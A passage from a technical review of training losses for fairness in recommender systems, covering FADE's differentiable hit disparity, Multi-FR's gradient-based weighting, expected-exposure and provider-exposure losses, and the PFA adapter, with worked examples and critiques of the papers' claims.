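A developer can average a smooth metric over each group of users, subtract one average from the other, and train the model to shrink the difference. Yoo and colleagues do this in FADE, a recommender that keeps learning as new data arrive. They found that without a fairness loss, the gap in quality between men and women, or between wearers of small and large clothing sizes, tended to persist or widen as the model updated. For each new batch of data, FADE starts from the existing model and minimises the usual sum $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}$, where the recommendation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is BPR and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}$ is the fairness loss.

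### A soft hit among five items

For every interaction in the new data, FADE takes the item the user chose and draws four random items that the user has not touched. These five form the candidate set $C$. FADE then computes a NeuralSort matrix $\hat P$ for their scores and reads off how strongly the chosen item belongs in position $k$. Yoo and colleagues call this Differentiable Hit:

$$\mathrm{DH}(C;k)=\hat P_{k,\cdot}\;y$$

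Here $y$ is a column with a 1 for the wanted item and 0 for the others. Summing DH over positions with the usual discounts would give a soft NDCG, but the fairness loss uses only $k=1$, which is a soft Hit@1. FADE also omits Sinkhorn scaling, which Yoo and colleagues say causes slow training and vanishing gradients in NeuralNDCG.

The differentiable performance disparity, or DPD, is the surrogate gap:

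$$\mathrm{DPD}=\frac{1}{|E_0|}\sum_{(u,i)\in E_0}\mathrm{DH}(C_{ui};1)-\frac{1}{|E_1|}\sum_{(u,i)\in E_1}\mathrm{DH}(C_{ui};1)$$

$E_0$ holds the interactions of the advantaged group and $E_1$ those of the disadvantaged group. In the five-item example, Ann and Bea each have one wanted item and four others, so their lists can serve as candidate sets. At FADE's temperature of 3, Ann's soft hit is 0.363 and Bea's is 0.258. The DPD is therefore 0.105, while the real gap in Hit@1 is 1.

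DPD also differs from the user-side gap in that it averages over interactions rather than users, so someone who rated 500 films has ten times the influence of someone who rated 50.

Drawing the candidates at random also makes the test easy. Suppose the wanted film ranks 363rd of the 3,628 films in the data. About a tenth of the catalogue outscores it, so the chance that none of four random films does is roughly 0.9⁴, or 0.66. At a temperature near zero, the film would count as a hit in about two draws out of three, although few users would scroll that far. DPD therefore reflects where a group's wanted items rank in the whole catalogue more than whether its users find one in the top 20.

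Yoo and colleagues report that results stayed fairly stable when they changed the number of random items in the fairness loss. The number of random items in the recommendation loss may matter more. *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* found that drawing more untouched items per chosen item raised average accuracy and helped active users, but made recommendations worse for inactive users. If the groups differ in activity, this setting can change the gap before any fairness loss is added.

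### Penalties for the gap

Minimising DPD directly would push it past parity towards its lowest value, −1, where every woman gets a perfect hit and no man gets a hit. The obvious fix is to use a penalty that is smallest when DPD is zero, such as its absolute value or square.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. *Beyond Parity* (2017), which trained a model to predict ratings, smoothed the kink with a variant of the Huber loss that used the square of the gap when the gap was below 1 and the absolute value otherwise. Predicted star ratings can be off by more than 1, so both cases can occur. Gaps in Hit@K or NDCG@K can't exceed 1, so the penalty is just the square unless the developer sets a much lower threshold.

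Yoo and colleagues first tried $-\ln\sigma(-|\mathrm{DPD}|)$, which has the same kink as the absolute value, and found training unstable. They then removed the absolute value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}=-\ln\sigma(-\mathrm{DPD})=\ln\!\left(1+e^{\mathrm{DPD}}\right)$$

This one-sided loss is smooth everywhere, but it has no minimum at zero either. The table gives the slope of each penalty at four values of the gap $g$. A positive slope means gradient descent lowers the gap.

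| Penalty | $g=0.5$ | $g=0.1$ | $g=0.01$ | $g=-0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Square | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Huber, threshold 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| FADE's first version | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| FADE's one-sided loss | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Only the one-sided loss still has a positive slope at −0.1, where the disadvantaged group is already better served.

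The one-sided loss has a practical advantage because FADE computes DPD on small batches, where the gap is noisy. If the true gap is zero but half the batches give 0.02 and half give −0.02, the absolute penalty averages 0.02 instead of zero. The average of the one-sided loss barely differs from its value at zero, because the loss is almost a straight line there.

### Where the one-sided loss settles

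The chain rule gives the gradient of FADE's fairness loss:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}=\sigma(\mathrm{DPD})\,\nabla\mathrm{DPD}$$

Yoo and colleagues argue that the factor $\sigma(\mathrm{DPD})$ makes the loss adaptive. When DPD falls below zero, the fairness loss weakens and the recommendation loss, which favours the advantaged group, brings DPD back up. The factor does have this effect, but the effect is small. DPD lies between −1 and 1, so the factor stays between 0.27 and 0.73, and it is 0.5 at parity. Going from a gap of 0.1 to a gap of −0.1 weakens the fairness gradient by about a tenth. For Ann and Bea, the loss is 0.7470, and a straight line with slope one half through the loss at parity gives 0.7456. Over the range that matters, FADE's fairness loss is close to $\tfrac12\mathrm{DPD}$ plus a constant.

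A toy model shows what this means for the fairness weight. Suppose the recommendation loss alone would settle at a gap of 0.20, and that it rises by $2(g-0.20)^2$ as the gap moves away from there. Adding each penalty with weight $\lambda$ and finding the minimum gives these final gaps:

| Penalty | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=0.8$ | $\lambda=1.6$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
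| Square | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| FADE's one-sided loss | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.24 |

With the absolute value, any weight of 0.8 or more gives parity, although real gradient steps would move the gap back and forth across zero because the slope doesn't shrink as the gap does. The square leaves some gap at every weight and never reverses it. The one-sided loss gives parity only at a weight of 1.6. At 4, the top of the range from which Yoo and colleagues chose $\lambda$, it turns a gap of 0.20 into a larger one in the other direction.

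Real training is more complicated than this, but FADE's sensitivity test found a similar pattern. As $\lambda$ rose, results tended to fall for the advantaged group and rise for the disadvantaged group. The gap shrank until $\lambda$ reached a best value, which differed between metrics. A developer who uses the one-sided loss has to search for that value and has no reason to expect it to stay the same as new data arrive.

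### What Proposition 3.3 guarantees

FADE comes with a theorem in support of dropping the absolute value. Consider one step of gradient descent, and assume that:

- the recommendation loss causes unfairness, in the sense that a step on that loss alone would raise DPD or leave it unchanged, $\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}},\nabla\mathrm{DPD}\rangle\le 0$;
- the fairness loss has some influence, $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}\neq 0$.

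Then there is a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ for which the step does not move DPD away from zero, as the step size goes to zero. The proof constructs the weight:

$$\lambda=\frac{-2\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}},\nabla\mathrm{DPD}\rangle}{\lVert\nabla\mathrm{DPD}\rVert^2}$$

With this choice, DPD changes at the rate

$$\big(1-2\sigma(\mathrm{DPD})\big)\cdot\big(-\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}},\nabla\mathrm{DPD}\rangle\big)$$

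The second factor is the rate at which the recommendation loss alone would raise DPD. The first factor has the opposite sign to DPD, so DPD moves slowly toward zero from either side. At a DPD of 0.1, the first factor is −0.05, so the gap closes at one twentieth of the speed at which the recommendation loss alone would widen it.

The proof is correct, but it covers a different procedure from the one FADE uses. The weight in the proof depends on the current gradients and would have to be recomputed at every step, whereas FADE keeps $\lambda$ fixed throughout training. The proposition does not establish where a fixed weight leads. It is also not specific to the one-sided loss. The conclusion would still hold if the fairness loss were simply DPD, because half the weight in the formula would exactly cancel the effect of the recommendation loss and leave DPD unchanged.

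The first premise can also fail. FADE fixes the advantaged group in advance as the one that dominates the data. If the recommendation loss favoured women for a while, both terms would lower DPD, and nothing in the loss would stop it from falling below zero.

A more direct way to target a particular gap is to set it as a limit. *Leave No One Behind* (2025), on recommenders that transfer knowledge from one domain to another, formulates the problem as maximising accuracy while keeping the absolute gap below a chosen $\varepsilon$. One could enforce this by raising $\lambda$ whenever the gap exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. According to the same paper, most approaches in practice minimise the gap directly without specifying a limit.

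### Which group moves

DPD falls when the disadvantaged group's soft hits rise or the advantaged group's soft hits drop, and its gradient drives both changes at once. In the full MovieLens data, DPD weights each interaction by a man at 1/627,933 and each interaction by a woman at −1/208,545. Gradient descent on the fairness loss therefore lowers the scores of films that men chose, relative to the men's other candidates, and raises the scores of films that women chose, about three times as strongly per interaction.

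Raising Bea's score for X from 1.30 to 2.13 is enough alone to bring DPD to zero, and both women then have the item they want in first place. Lowering Ann's score for V from 2.00 to 1.06 alone also brings DPD to zero, but by levelling down. The fairness loss is 0.693 in both cases, so it doesn't favour the first change. Only the recommendation loss does, because it falls when X's score rises and grows when V's score drops.

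How well this protects the advantaged group depends on $\lambda$ and on the model. In FADE's experiments the disadvantaged group gained 2.06% on average and the advantaged group lost 3.37%, so the gap narrowed partly because recommendations for the advantaged group got worse.

Medda and colleagues (2023), in *GNNUERS*, deliberately lowered the better-off group's recommendation quality to explain where a gap comes from. They studied recommenders built on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between users and the items they have interacted with. They froze a trained model and searched for links whose removal would shrink the squared gap in ApproxNDCG (temperature 0.1) between two groups. Deleting a link can help one group and hurt the other, so the aims of raising the worse-off group's metric and lowering the better-off group's metric interfered with each other. They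 therefore blocked the gradient from the worse-off group's metric. The search could then close the gap only by removing the interactions that give the better-off group its lead.

That makes sense for an explanation, but it would be perverse as a training method. Medda and colleagues point out that if nobody received any relevant items, there would be no disparity, but the system would be useless. A developer could reverse the switch and stop the gradient through the better-off group's metric, so that the fairness loss rewards only improvements for the worse-off group. This would not be a complete safeguard, because the two groups share the item parameters, and a change that helps one can still hurt the other.

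A gap can be closed without making recommendations worse for anyone, though. A later method adds links to the graph instead of deleting them. *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (2024) reproduced this method on more models, and in some cases the gap closed and overall NDCG rose, including for one model on MovieLens and in several results on a larger music dataset. The reproduction suggests that larger datasets benefit more.

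### Letting the gradients choose the weights

FADE has one fairness term and one weight. *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses up to four fairness terms, two for users and two for items. Searching over four weights by hand takes a lot of work, so its system, Multi-FR, computes the weights during training.

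Its user-side loss compares whole lists. For each group, Multi-FR averages NDCG@1, NDCG@2 and so on up to NDCG@20 and collects the averages in a vector $\mathbf{m}$. The loss is the mean squared distance between the vectors of every pair of $n$ groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{user}}=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lVert \mathbf{m}_i-\mathbf{m}_j\rVert^2$$

Wu and colleagues compare NDCG at every list length because users look mostly at the top, so a list should be fair at every length. Differences near the top therefore count more. For Ann and Bea with lists of three, the vectors of NDCG@1, NDCG@2 and NDCG@3 are (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0.5), and the squared distance is 2.25, against 0.25 for NDCG@3 alone. If Ann's item were second instead of first, the distance would drop to 0.42. The formula also handles more than two groups. Seven age bands make 21 pairs, and every pair counts equally, however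 few users a band contains.

To make NDCG differentiable, Multi-FR uses the sigmoid positions of ApproxNDCG, with a temperature between 0.001 and 0.1. For the weights, it uses the multiple gradient descent algorithm. At each batch it computes the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$ of every loss and finds the weighted average with the smallest length:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i\Big\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i\alpha_i=1,\ \alpha_i\ge 0$$

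If this shortest average is not zero, a small step against it lowers all the losses at once. If it is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, which means that no small change improves every loss. For two losses there is a formula for the weight of the first:

$$\alpha=\frac{(\nabla\mathcal{L}_2-\nabla\mathcal{L}_1)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_2}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_1-\nabla\mathcal{L}_2\rVert^2}$$

with the result clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Take a model with two parameters, a recommendation gradient of (2, 1) and a fairness gradient of (−1, 1). The losses disagree about the first parameter. The formula gives the recommendation loss a weight of 1/3, and the combined gradient is (0, 1). The step leaves the disputed parameter alone and moves the other, which lowers both losses at the same rate.

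Multi-FR uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm when there are more than two losses. The algorithm starts from random weights, finds the gradient with the smallest dot product with the current weighted average, uses the two-loss formula to shift weight toward that gradient, and repeats until the weights stop changing.

This removes the search for $\lambda$, but the balance between the losses still depends on the scale chosen for each. The shortest weighted average of the gradients gives more weight to the smaller one. If the two gradients are at right angles and the fairness gradient is a tenth as long as the other, the longer one gets a weight of 1/101. Multiplying the fairness loss by ten would make the gradients equally long and give each a weight of one half. Wu and colleagues include an optional step that normalises the gradients.

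Another problem with the squared gap is that its gradient is zero whenever the gap is zero. At exact parity, the algorithm can therefore put all the weight on fairness, obtain an average gradient of zero, and stop, however bad the recommendations are. A model that serves men and women equally badly is Pareto stationary by this definition, even if another model has the same gap and far better lists. Batch noise makes an exact zero unlikely in practice, but a small gap still produces a small gradient, which then receives most of the weight. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto stationarity is only a necessary condition for Pareto optimality. They call their solutions optimal under mild assumptions, but here that claim depends heavily on the assumptions.

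Multi-FR then trains the model five times and keeps the run whose largest loss is smallest. This rule also compares the losses in their raw units, so if the recommendation loss is always the largest, the choice of run depends on that loss alone.

In plots of accuracy against fairness, Multi-FR did better than a search over fixed weights on all three datasets. The comparison slightly favors Multi-FR, because each fixed-weight point is an average of five runs, while each Multi-FR point is one run selected from five. The size of the reported user-side gap is also puzzling. On the smallest MovieLens set, with lists of ten, the disparity between men and women fell from 1.358 to 0.988. By the formula, a disparity of 1.358 would require a typical NDCG gap of 0.37 at each list length. Average NDCG@10 over all users was only 0.264, so one gender's recommendations would have to be more than three times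 as good as the other's. The reported values are probably on another scale, and the 27% reduction is hard to interpret without knowing which.

The method is also slow because each extra loss needs its own gradient. On the larger MovieLens set, training took about three hours with one gender term and seven with all four fairness terms.

### User-side losses in 2025 and 2026

*FairDgcl* (2024) describes two ways to deal with ranking metrics' lack of a useful gradient. One is to build a differentiable surrogate for the fairness metric, and the other is to remove information about the sensitive attribute from the model. Newer user-side methods have tended to remove that information, or to compare groups on a quantity that is easier to differentiate than a smooth ranking metric.

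*Post-Training Fairness Control* removes information about gender from the numbers that the recommender stores for each user. It trains a second network to predict the user's gender from those numbers, and trains the recommender to make the predictions fail. The paper proves a bound on the difference between the groups' average predicted preferences. This doesn't bound the gap in quality, because a model can predict the same average preference for both groups and still rank wanted items higher for men than for women.

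The method trains several levels of fairness at once so that an operator can choose one later without retraining. To keep the levels in order, it applies $\ln(1+e^x)$ to the change in each user's fairness loss from one level to the next stricter one. FADE's one-sided loss uses the same function, but it fits better here because a stricter level should be at least as fair as the one before it, and exceeding that minimum does no harm.

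It also adjusts the fairness weight from level to level:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\left[1-\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}^{(t)}-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}^{(t+1)}}{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}^{(t)}}\right]$$

The rule is meant to give fairness more weight when a stricter level has not improved enough. But the bracket simplifies to $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}^{(t+1)}/\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}^{(t)}$, and both losses are negative by definition, so improvement makes the new loss more negative and the ratio larger. As printed, the rule raises the weight every time, and raises it most where fairness has improved most.

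*Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) revisits a method that compares matched users instead of whole groups. The method uses constrained dominant sets, a clustering technique, to find advantaged users who resemble each disadvantaged user. It then trains the model to narrow the difference between how well it learns the disadvantaged user and how well it learns the matched advantaged users.

*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, 2026) uses the simplest recent loss. It takes the difference between the ordinary training losses for men and women and smooths the absolute value with a Huber loss. The paper's results without any attack, on MovieLens with lists of 50, show how differently the same penalty can work on two models. The values are NDCG multiplied by 100.

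| Model | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, a neural recommender | 5.25 | 5.16 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| LightGCN, a graph-based recommender | 6.06 | 5.87 | 6.17 | 6.08 |

The gap between men and women shrank with both models, from 0.09 to 0.05 for NCF (now in women's favour) and from 0.19 to 0.09 for LightGCN. Both groups gained with LightGCN, but with NCF men lost 16% of their NDCG and women lost 13%, even though the original gap was under 2%. The fairness weight was 10 for NCF and 5 for LightGCN, which may partly explain this difference.

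In the newest work, *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* trains on a smooth NDCG to protect accuracy rather than to close a gap between user groups. Its fairness term concerns the exposure of providers.

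## How is unequal exposure of items and providers turned into a training loss?

A provider's exposure depends on where its items appear in many users' lists. To include exposure in the training loss, a developer replaces each item's position with a smooth approximation, calculates how much attention the item would receive there, adds up the attention by provider, and penalises the distance between each provider's total and a target.

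Both kinds of smoothing described earlier can supply the exposure. With a soft position, one reads off the attention at that position, for example $1/\log_2(1+\hat\pi_i)$. With a soft permutation matrix, one averages the attention over all the positions the item partly occupies:

$$\hat e_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat P_{k,i}\,b_k,\qquad b_k=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)}$$

The matrix and soft positions can give the same item different exposures. If an item is half in first place and half in third, its exposure is (1 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75 using the matrix, but 0.63 using its soft position of 2. With a doubly stochastic matrix, the exposures of all items also add up to exactly the total exposure in one real list, which soft positions don't guarantee.

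### From a soft matrix to a loss

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* takes the matrix route in its method, PFA. It adds up $\hat e_i$ over all users and all items of provider $s$, and divides by the total to get the provider's share $p_s$. It then compares the shares with target shares $t_s$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and positive otherwise:

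$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_s p_s\ln\frac{p_s}{t_s}$$

Suppose the site from the earlier example shows Ann and Bea two items each, chosen from V, W and X. Provider P owns V and W, and provider Q owns X. The scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 for Ann and 1.8, 1.4 and 1.3 for Bea. An odd-even sorting network with PFA's arctangent swaps and its steepness of 10 gives these weights:

| Item (provider) | Ann, 1st place | Ann, 2nd place | Ann, exposure | Bea, 1st place | Bea, 2nd place | Bea, exposure |
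|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (P) | 0.878 | 0.117 | 0.952 | 0.849 | 0.135 | 0.934 |
| W (P) | 0.117 | 0.815 | 0.631 | 0.134 | 0.675 | 0.560 |
| X (Q) | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.190 | 0.137 |

P's exposure is 3.077 and Q's is 0.185, so their shares are 94.3% and 5.7%. If each should have half, the loss is

$$0.943\ln\frac{0.943}{0.5}+0.057\ln\frac{0.057}{0.5}=0.475$$

In the real lists, both women see V and then W. P has all the exposure, so the real loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If Bea's score for X rises from 1.30 to 1.35, the real loss stays at 0.693, but the smooth loss falls to 0.434 because Q's share grows to 7.2%. When X overtakes W at 1.40, the real loss drops to 0.202.

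The KL loss depends only on total exposure, so a little more exposure for X changes the loss by the same amount whether Ann or Bea sees it, even though only Bea wants X. In this example the slope happens to be steeper for Bea because her scores for W and X are nearly tied, but in general a separate accuracy term is needed to direct exposure toward users who want the item.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) puts the target first and minimises $\sum_i t_i\ln(t_i/p_i)$, where $t_i$ is item $i$'s share of the total relevance and $p_i$ is its share of the exposure. A relevant item with no exposure makes this loss infinite, whereas an excluded provider adds very little to PFA's loss. For example, one of PFA's datasets contains beers from 1,645 breweries. If one brewery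 got no exposure and the others shared it equally, PFA's loss would be only $\ln(1645/1644)$, or about 0.0006. PFA therefore penalises domination by a few providers much more than the exclusion of a few.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also allow the loss to be any other differentiable function of exposure. They use a policy-gradient method to estimate its gradient from sampled rankings, so they don't need smooth approximations of item positions.

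### Choosing the target

PFA's default target gives each of $L$ providers a share of $1/L$, however many items each one sells. When all five items from the first example are shown, P's two items get a total exposure of 1.63 and Q's three get 1.32. These are shares of 55% and 45%, so the KL loss is only 0.006, even though the average item from P gets nearly twice as much exposure as the average item from Q. A target proportional to catalogue size, 40% for P and 60% for Q, raises the loss to 0.048 for the same lists. A seller could game either rule, doubling its target share by opening a second account under the first or by listing more items under the second.

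Multi-FR, the system with automatic weights from the previous section, bases its target on relevance instead. Wu and colleagues assume that attention falls by a constant factor $\gamma$ with each position. For each user, the items in that user's history should share the attention at the top of the list equally, and all other items should share the rest. Multi-FR averages the actual and the target exposure over the items of each group, and its producer loss is the squared distance between the two sets of averages:

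$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{producer}}=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon^*\rVert^2$$

The groups are either five popularity bands, each with a fifth of the items, or 18 film genres. They stand in for providers, which most public datasets don't identify.

This target is much less ambitious than equal shares. Popular films have the most interactions by definition, so they get the highest target. The loss discourages a recommender from exaggerating their lead but doesn't require it to eliminate that lead. This is reasonable if past interactions measure what people want, but if they partly reflect what an earlier recommender showed, the target preserves that recommender's bias.

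### Random lists and expected exposure

Even with a perfect model of what users want, a fixed list treats equally relevant items unequally, because one of them has to come first. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, therefore consider systems that draw a new random order each time. They propose that items of the same relevance should get the same exposure on average over these draws. If $m$ items are relevant, the target for each is the average attention over the first $m$ places:

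$$\epsilon^*=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\gamma^i=\frac{1-\gamma^m}{m(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and two relevant items, a fixed list gives them exposures of 1 and 0.5, while the target is 0.75 each. The squared error splits into three parts:

$$\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon^*\rVert^2=\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2-2\,\epsilon\cdot\epsilon^*+\lVert\epsilon^*\rVert^2$$

The first part grows as exposure becomes more concentrated, the second rewards exposure for relevant items, and the third is constant. The fixed list scores 1.25 − 2.25 + 1.125 = 0.125. If the system puts each item first half the time, the first part falls to 1.125 and the error is zero. Randomising does not reduce relevance here, but it does when the system also shuffles irrelevant items into the top places. Diaz and colleagues therefore weight the first two parts separately in training. To even out exposure between groups, they replace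 the individual exposures in the first part with group totals.

The random orders come from the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the first place by drawing an item with probability proportional to $e^{s}$, removes that item, draws again for the second place, and so on. Bea would see V first in 35% of draws and X first in 21%. Adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to every score and then sorting produces random orders with exactly the same probabilities. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so once the sort is smoothed, a gradient can pass through the noisy scores to the parameters.

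Diaz and colleagues convert the noisy scores into softmax probabilities $\tilde p$ and compute a soft position, counted from zero:

$$\tilde r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\!\left(\frac{\tilde p_j-\tilde p_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The exposure in one draw is $\gamma^{\tilde r_i}$, and the average over 20 draws goes into the loss.

Dividing a difference of probabilities by $\tau$ can make soft positions very inaccurate in a large catalogue. For example, suppose one of the 3,706 films of MovieLens holds 10% of the probability, the others share the rest equally, and $\tau = 0.1$. The film ranks first, but each comparison with another film adds about 0.27 to its soft position, which comes to nearly 1,000, so its computed exposure would be practically zero. Diaz and colleagues avoid this with straight-through estimation, which computes the loss from the true positions.

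They tested the method on the WEB10K search data. They measured the area under a curve that plots relevance against the concentration of exposure as the amount of randomness varies, so higher is better. Training on individual exposure raised the area from 0.229, for a standard loss with random lists added afterwards, to 0.238. For exposure between groups of web pages, the group loss raised it from 0.112, for the better of two standard losses, to 0.178. Adding randomness to an ordinary model therefore works almost as well as training on exposure for individual items, while groups benefit much more from a loss of their own.

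*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022), from the same team as Multi-FR, extends this work to groups of both users and items. It defines six measures, each of which pairs individual users, groups of users or all users with individual items or groups of items. Every measure starts from the difference between actual and target exposure for each user and item. The measures vary in how much they average these differences before squaring them, and this determines which errors can cancel out.

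Their example is a job site with two men, two women, and four equally suitable jobs, two of them well paid. The site shows one job at a time, so each person should see each job a quarter of the time. Suppose instead that each person sees only two of the jobs, half the time each:

| Who sees what | Individuals and single jobs | Men or women, high or low pay | Everyone, high or low pay |
|---|---|---|---|
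| Each person sees one job with high pay and one with low pay | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Men see high pay, women see low pay | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Everyone sees high pay | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The measure for individuals doesn't distinguish between these three systems. The measure for everyone fails to detect the segregation of men and women because the errors for the two groups cancel out.

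The training method, known as JME-fairness, adds the group measure to the individual one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{II-F}+\alpha\,\text{GG-F}$$

The first column of numbers gives II-F and the second gives GG-F. The II-F term is necessary because a model could minimize GG-F without learning what any individual user likes. It also replaces the usual recommendation loss, because its target puts each user's relevant items at the top. On two MovieLens datasets, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduced GG-F significantly, while the increase in II-F was not significant.

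Both JME-fairness and the producer side of Multi-FR draw random orders with Gumbel noise and use the same formula for soft positions. In print, Wu and colleagues put the soft position directly into the exposure, which would run into the problem with large catalogues. But they say they follow Diaz and colleagues, so their code may include the straight-through step. The soft-position formula also requires a lot of computation. JME-fairness averages 100 orders per user and trains on 32 users at a time, so ranking all 3,706 films would take about 44 billion comparisons per training step.

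Wu and colleagues warn that the relevance labels used to set the target exposure probably carry historical bias. For groups of items, they suggest that the exposure each group would get in completely random lists may be a better target. Each group's exposure would then be proportional to its size, regardless of what users had clicked before.

### Exposure in the first K places

A gap computed over the whole list includes places that nobody looks at. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, count only items among the first K. They use a definition of exposure that needs no positions at all, the item's softmax share:

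$$e_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For each user, the loss is half the squared difference between the two groups' averages, where items outside the first K count as zero.

To select the first K without a sort, they look for a threshold $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{K+\varepsilon}{n}\,\theta+\frac1n\sum_i\max(s_i-\theta,\,0),\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1$$

The slope in $\theta$ is $(K+\varepsilon-m)/n$, where $m$ is the number of scores above $\theta$. It is negative when $m$ is greater than $K$ and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at the (K+1)-th highest score. A smooth version of the maximum and a small quadratic term make the threshold differentiable. A sigmoid of $s_i-\theta$ then replaces the yes-or-no selection.

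For Ann and K = 2, the threshold before smoothing is 1.1, the score of X. An ordinary sigmoid gives the five items selection weights of 0.71, 0.60, 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29. X counts as half selected although it just missed the list, and the weights add up to 2.48 rather than 2. LapSum's threshold, described earlier, avoids this excess.

Training on this loss needs more than ordinary stochastic gradients. Those work when the loss is a plain average over the data, because a random batch then gives the right gradient on average. Here the averages are inside a division and a square:

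$$U=\frac12\left(\frac{a-b}{c}\right)^2$$

For each user, $a$ and $b$ are the two groups' averages of $e^{s}$ times the selection weight, and $c$ is the sum of $e^{s}$ over all items. Batch estimates of $a$, $b$ and $c$ can be correct on average and still give the wrong $U$ and gradient. For example, if $c$ is 2 and half the batches give an estimate of 1 and half give 3, the estimates are correct on average. But the average of their reciprocals is 0.67 instead of 0.50, so the exposures come out a third too high.

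Zhang and colleagues reduce this error with running averages. For each user, they store estimates of $a$, $b$ and $c$ and move each one part of the way toward the value in the latest batch:

$$u_{\text{new}}=\mu\,\hat g_{\text{batch}}+(1-\mu)\,u_{\text{old}}$$

The outer derivatives in the chain rule, those of the square and the division, use the stored values, while the inner derivatives use the current batch. In a test on horror and other films, $\mu=0.2$ gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than $\mu=1$, which retains nothing from earlier batches.

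The same problem affects other exposure losses. PFA trains on batches of 256 users with lists of 20, so each batch has 5,120 places for 1,645 breweries, or about three per brewery. Exposure within a batch will look uneven even if every brewery gets its fair share over all users.

The method comes with a theorem that training reaches a point where the gradient of the full loss is close to zero. But in practice Zhang and colleagues ignore the gradient of the selection weights, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran. Ignoring this gradient also removes any direct reward for moving an item across the cut-off, so the loss changes only how much exposure the selected items get.

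A more serious weakness is that the softmax share depends on the scores as well as the order. With exact selection of the first two items, the gap between P and Q in Ann's list is 0.33. Dividing all her scores by ten leaves the list unchanged but reduces the gap to 0.21. In a large catalogue, a model could bring the gap close to zero by pushing all scores together, without reordering any items. The ranking loss partly counteracts this. But Zhang and colleagues also use the softmax share to evaluate the trained models, so their reported improvements in fairness may partly reflect smaller differences between scores. They tested lists of 50, 100 and 200 items, which are longer than most recommenders show. The method also handles only two groups.

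### An adapter for a finished recommender

The methods so far train the whole recommender, and a change of target means training it again. PFA freezes the recommender and trains a small network, the adapter, to correct its scores:

$$\tilde s_{ui}=s_{ui}+\Delta(\mathbf{e}_u,\mathbf{e}_i)$$

The adapter takes as input the numbers $\mathbf{e}_u$ and $\mathbf{e}_i$ that the recommender stores for the user and the item. It has only 2,113 parameters in its standard form. Once trained, it needs neither provider labels nor a separate re-ranking step.

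In a comparison of adapter sizes, exposure was more equal when corrections could differ between users. With a single layer, the correction is a weighted sum of the user's numbers plus a weighted sum of the item's numbers. The user's part shifts all of that user's scores equally and can't change their order, so the adapter can only give each item the same bonus for everyone. This reduced the Gini index of provider exposure, which is zero when all providers get the same amount, from 0.726 to 0.659 on Amazon beauty products. Adding a second layer allows personal corrections, which lowered the index to 0.628 but reduced accuracy more.

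PFA also refines the KL loss. One overall number can hide the difference between a system in which big brands crowd out small ones and a system in which a few small brands take all the exposure meant for small brands. The paper sorts providers by past exposure into a head group (the top 20%), a middle group (60%) and a tail group (20%), and splits the divergence:

$$D(\mathbf{p}\,\Vert\,\mathbf{t})=\underbrace{D(\mathbf{p}^G\Vert\,\mathbf{t}^G)}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_c p^G_c\,D(\mathbf{p}^{(c)}\Vert\,\mathbf{t}^{(c)})}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_c p^G_c\ln\frac{t^G_c}{\bar t^G_c}}_{\text{mismatch of targets}}$$

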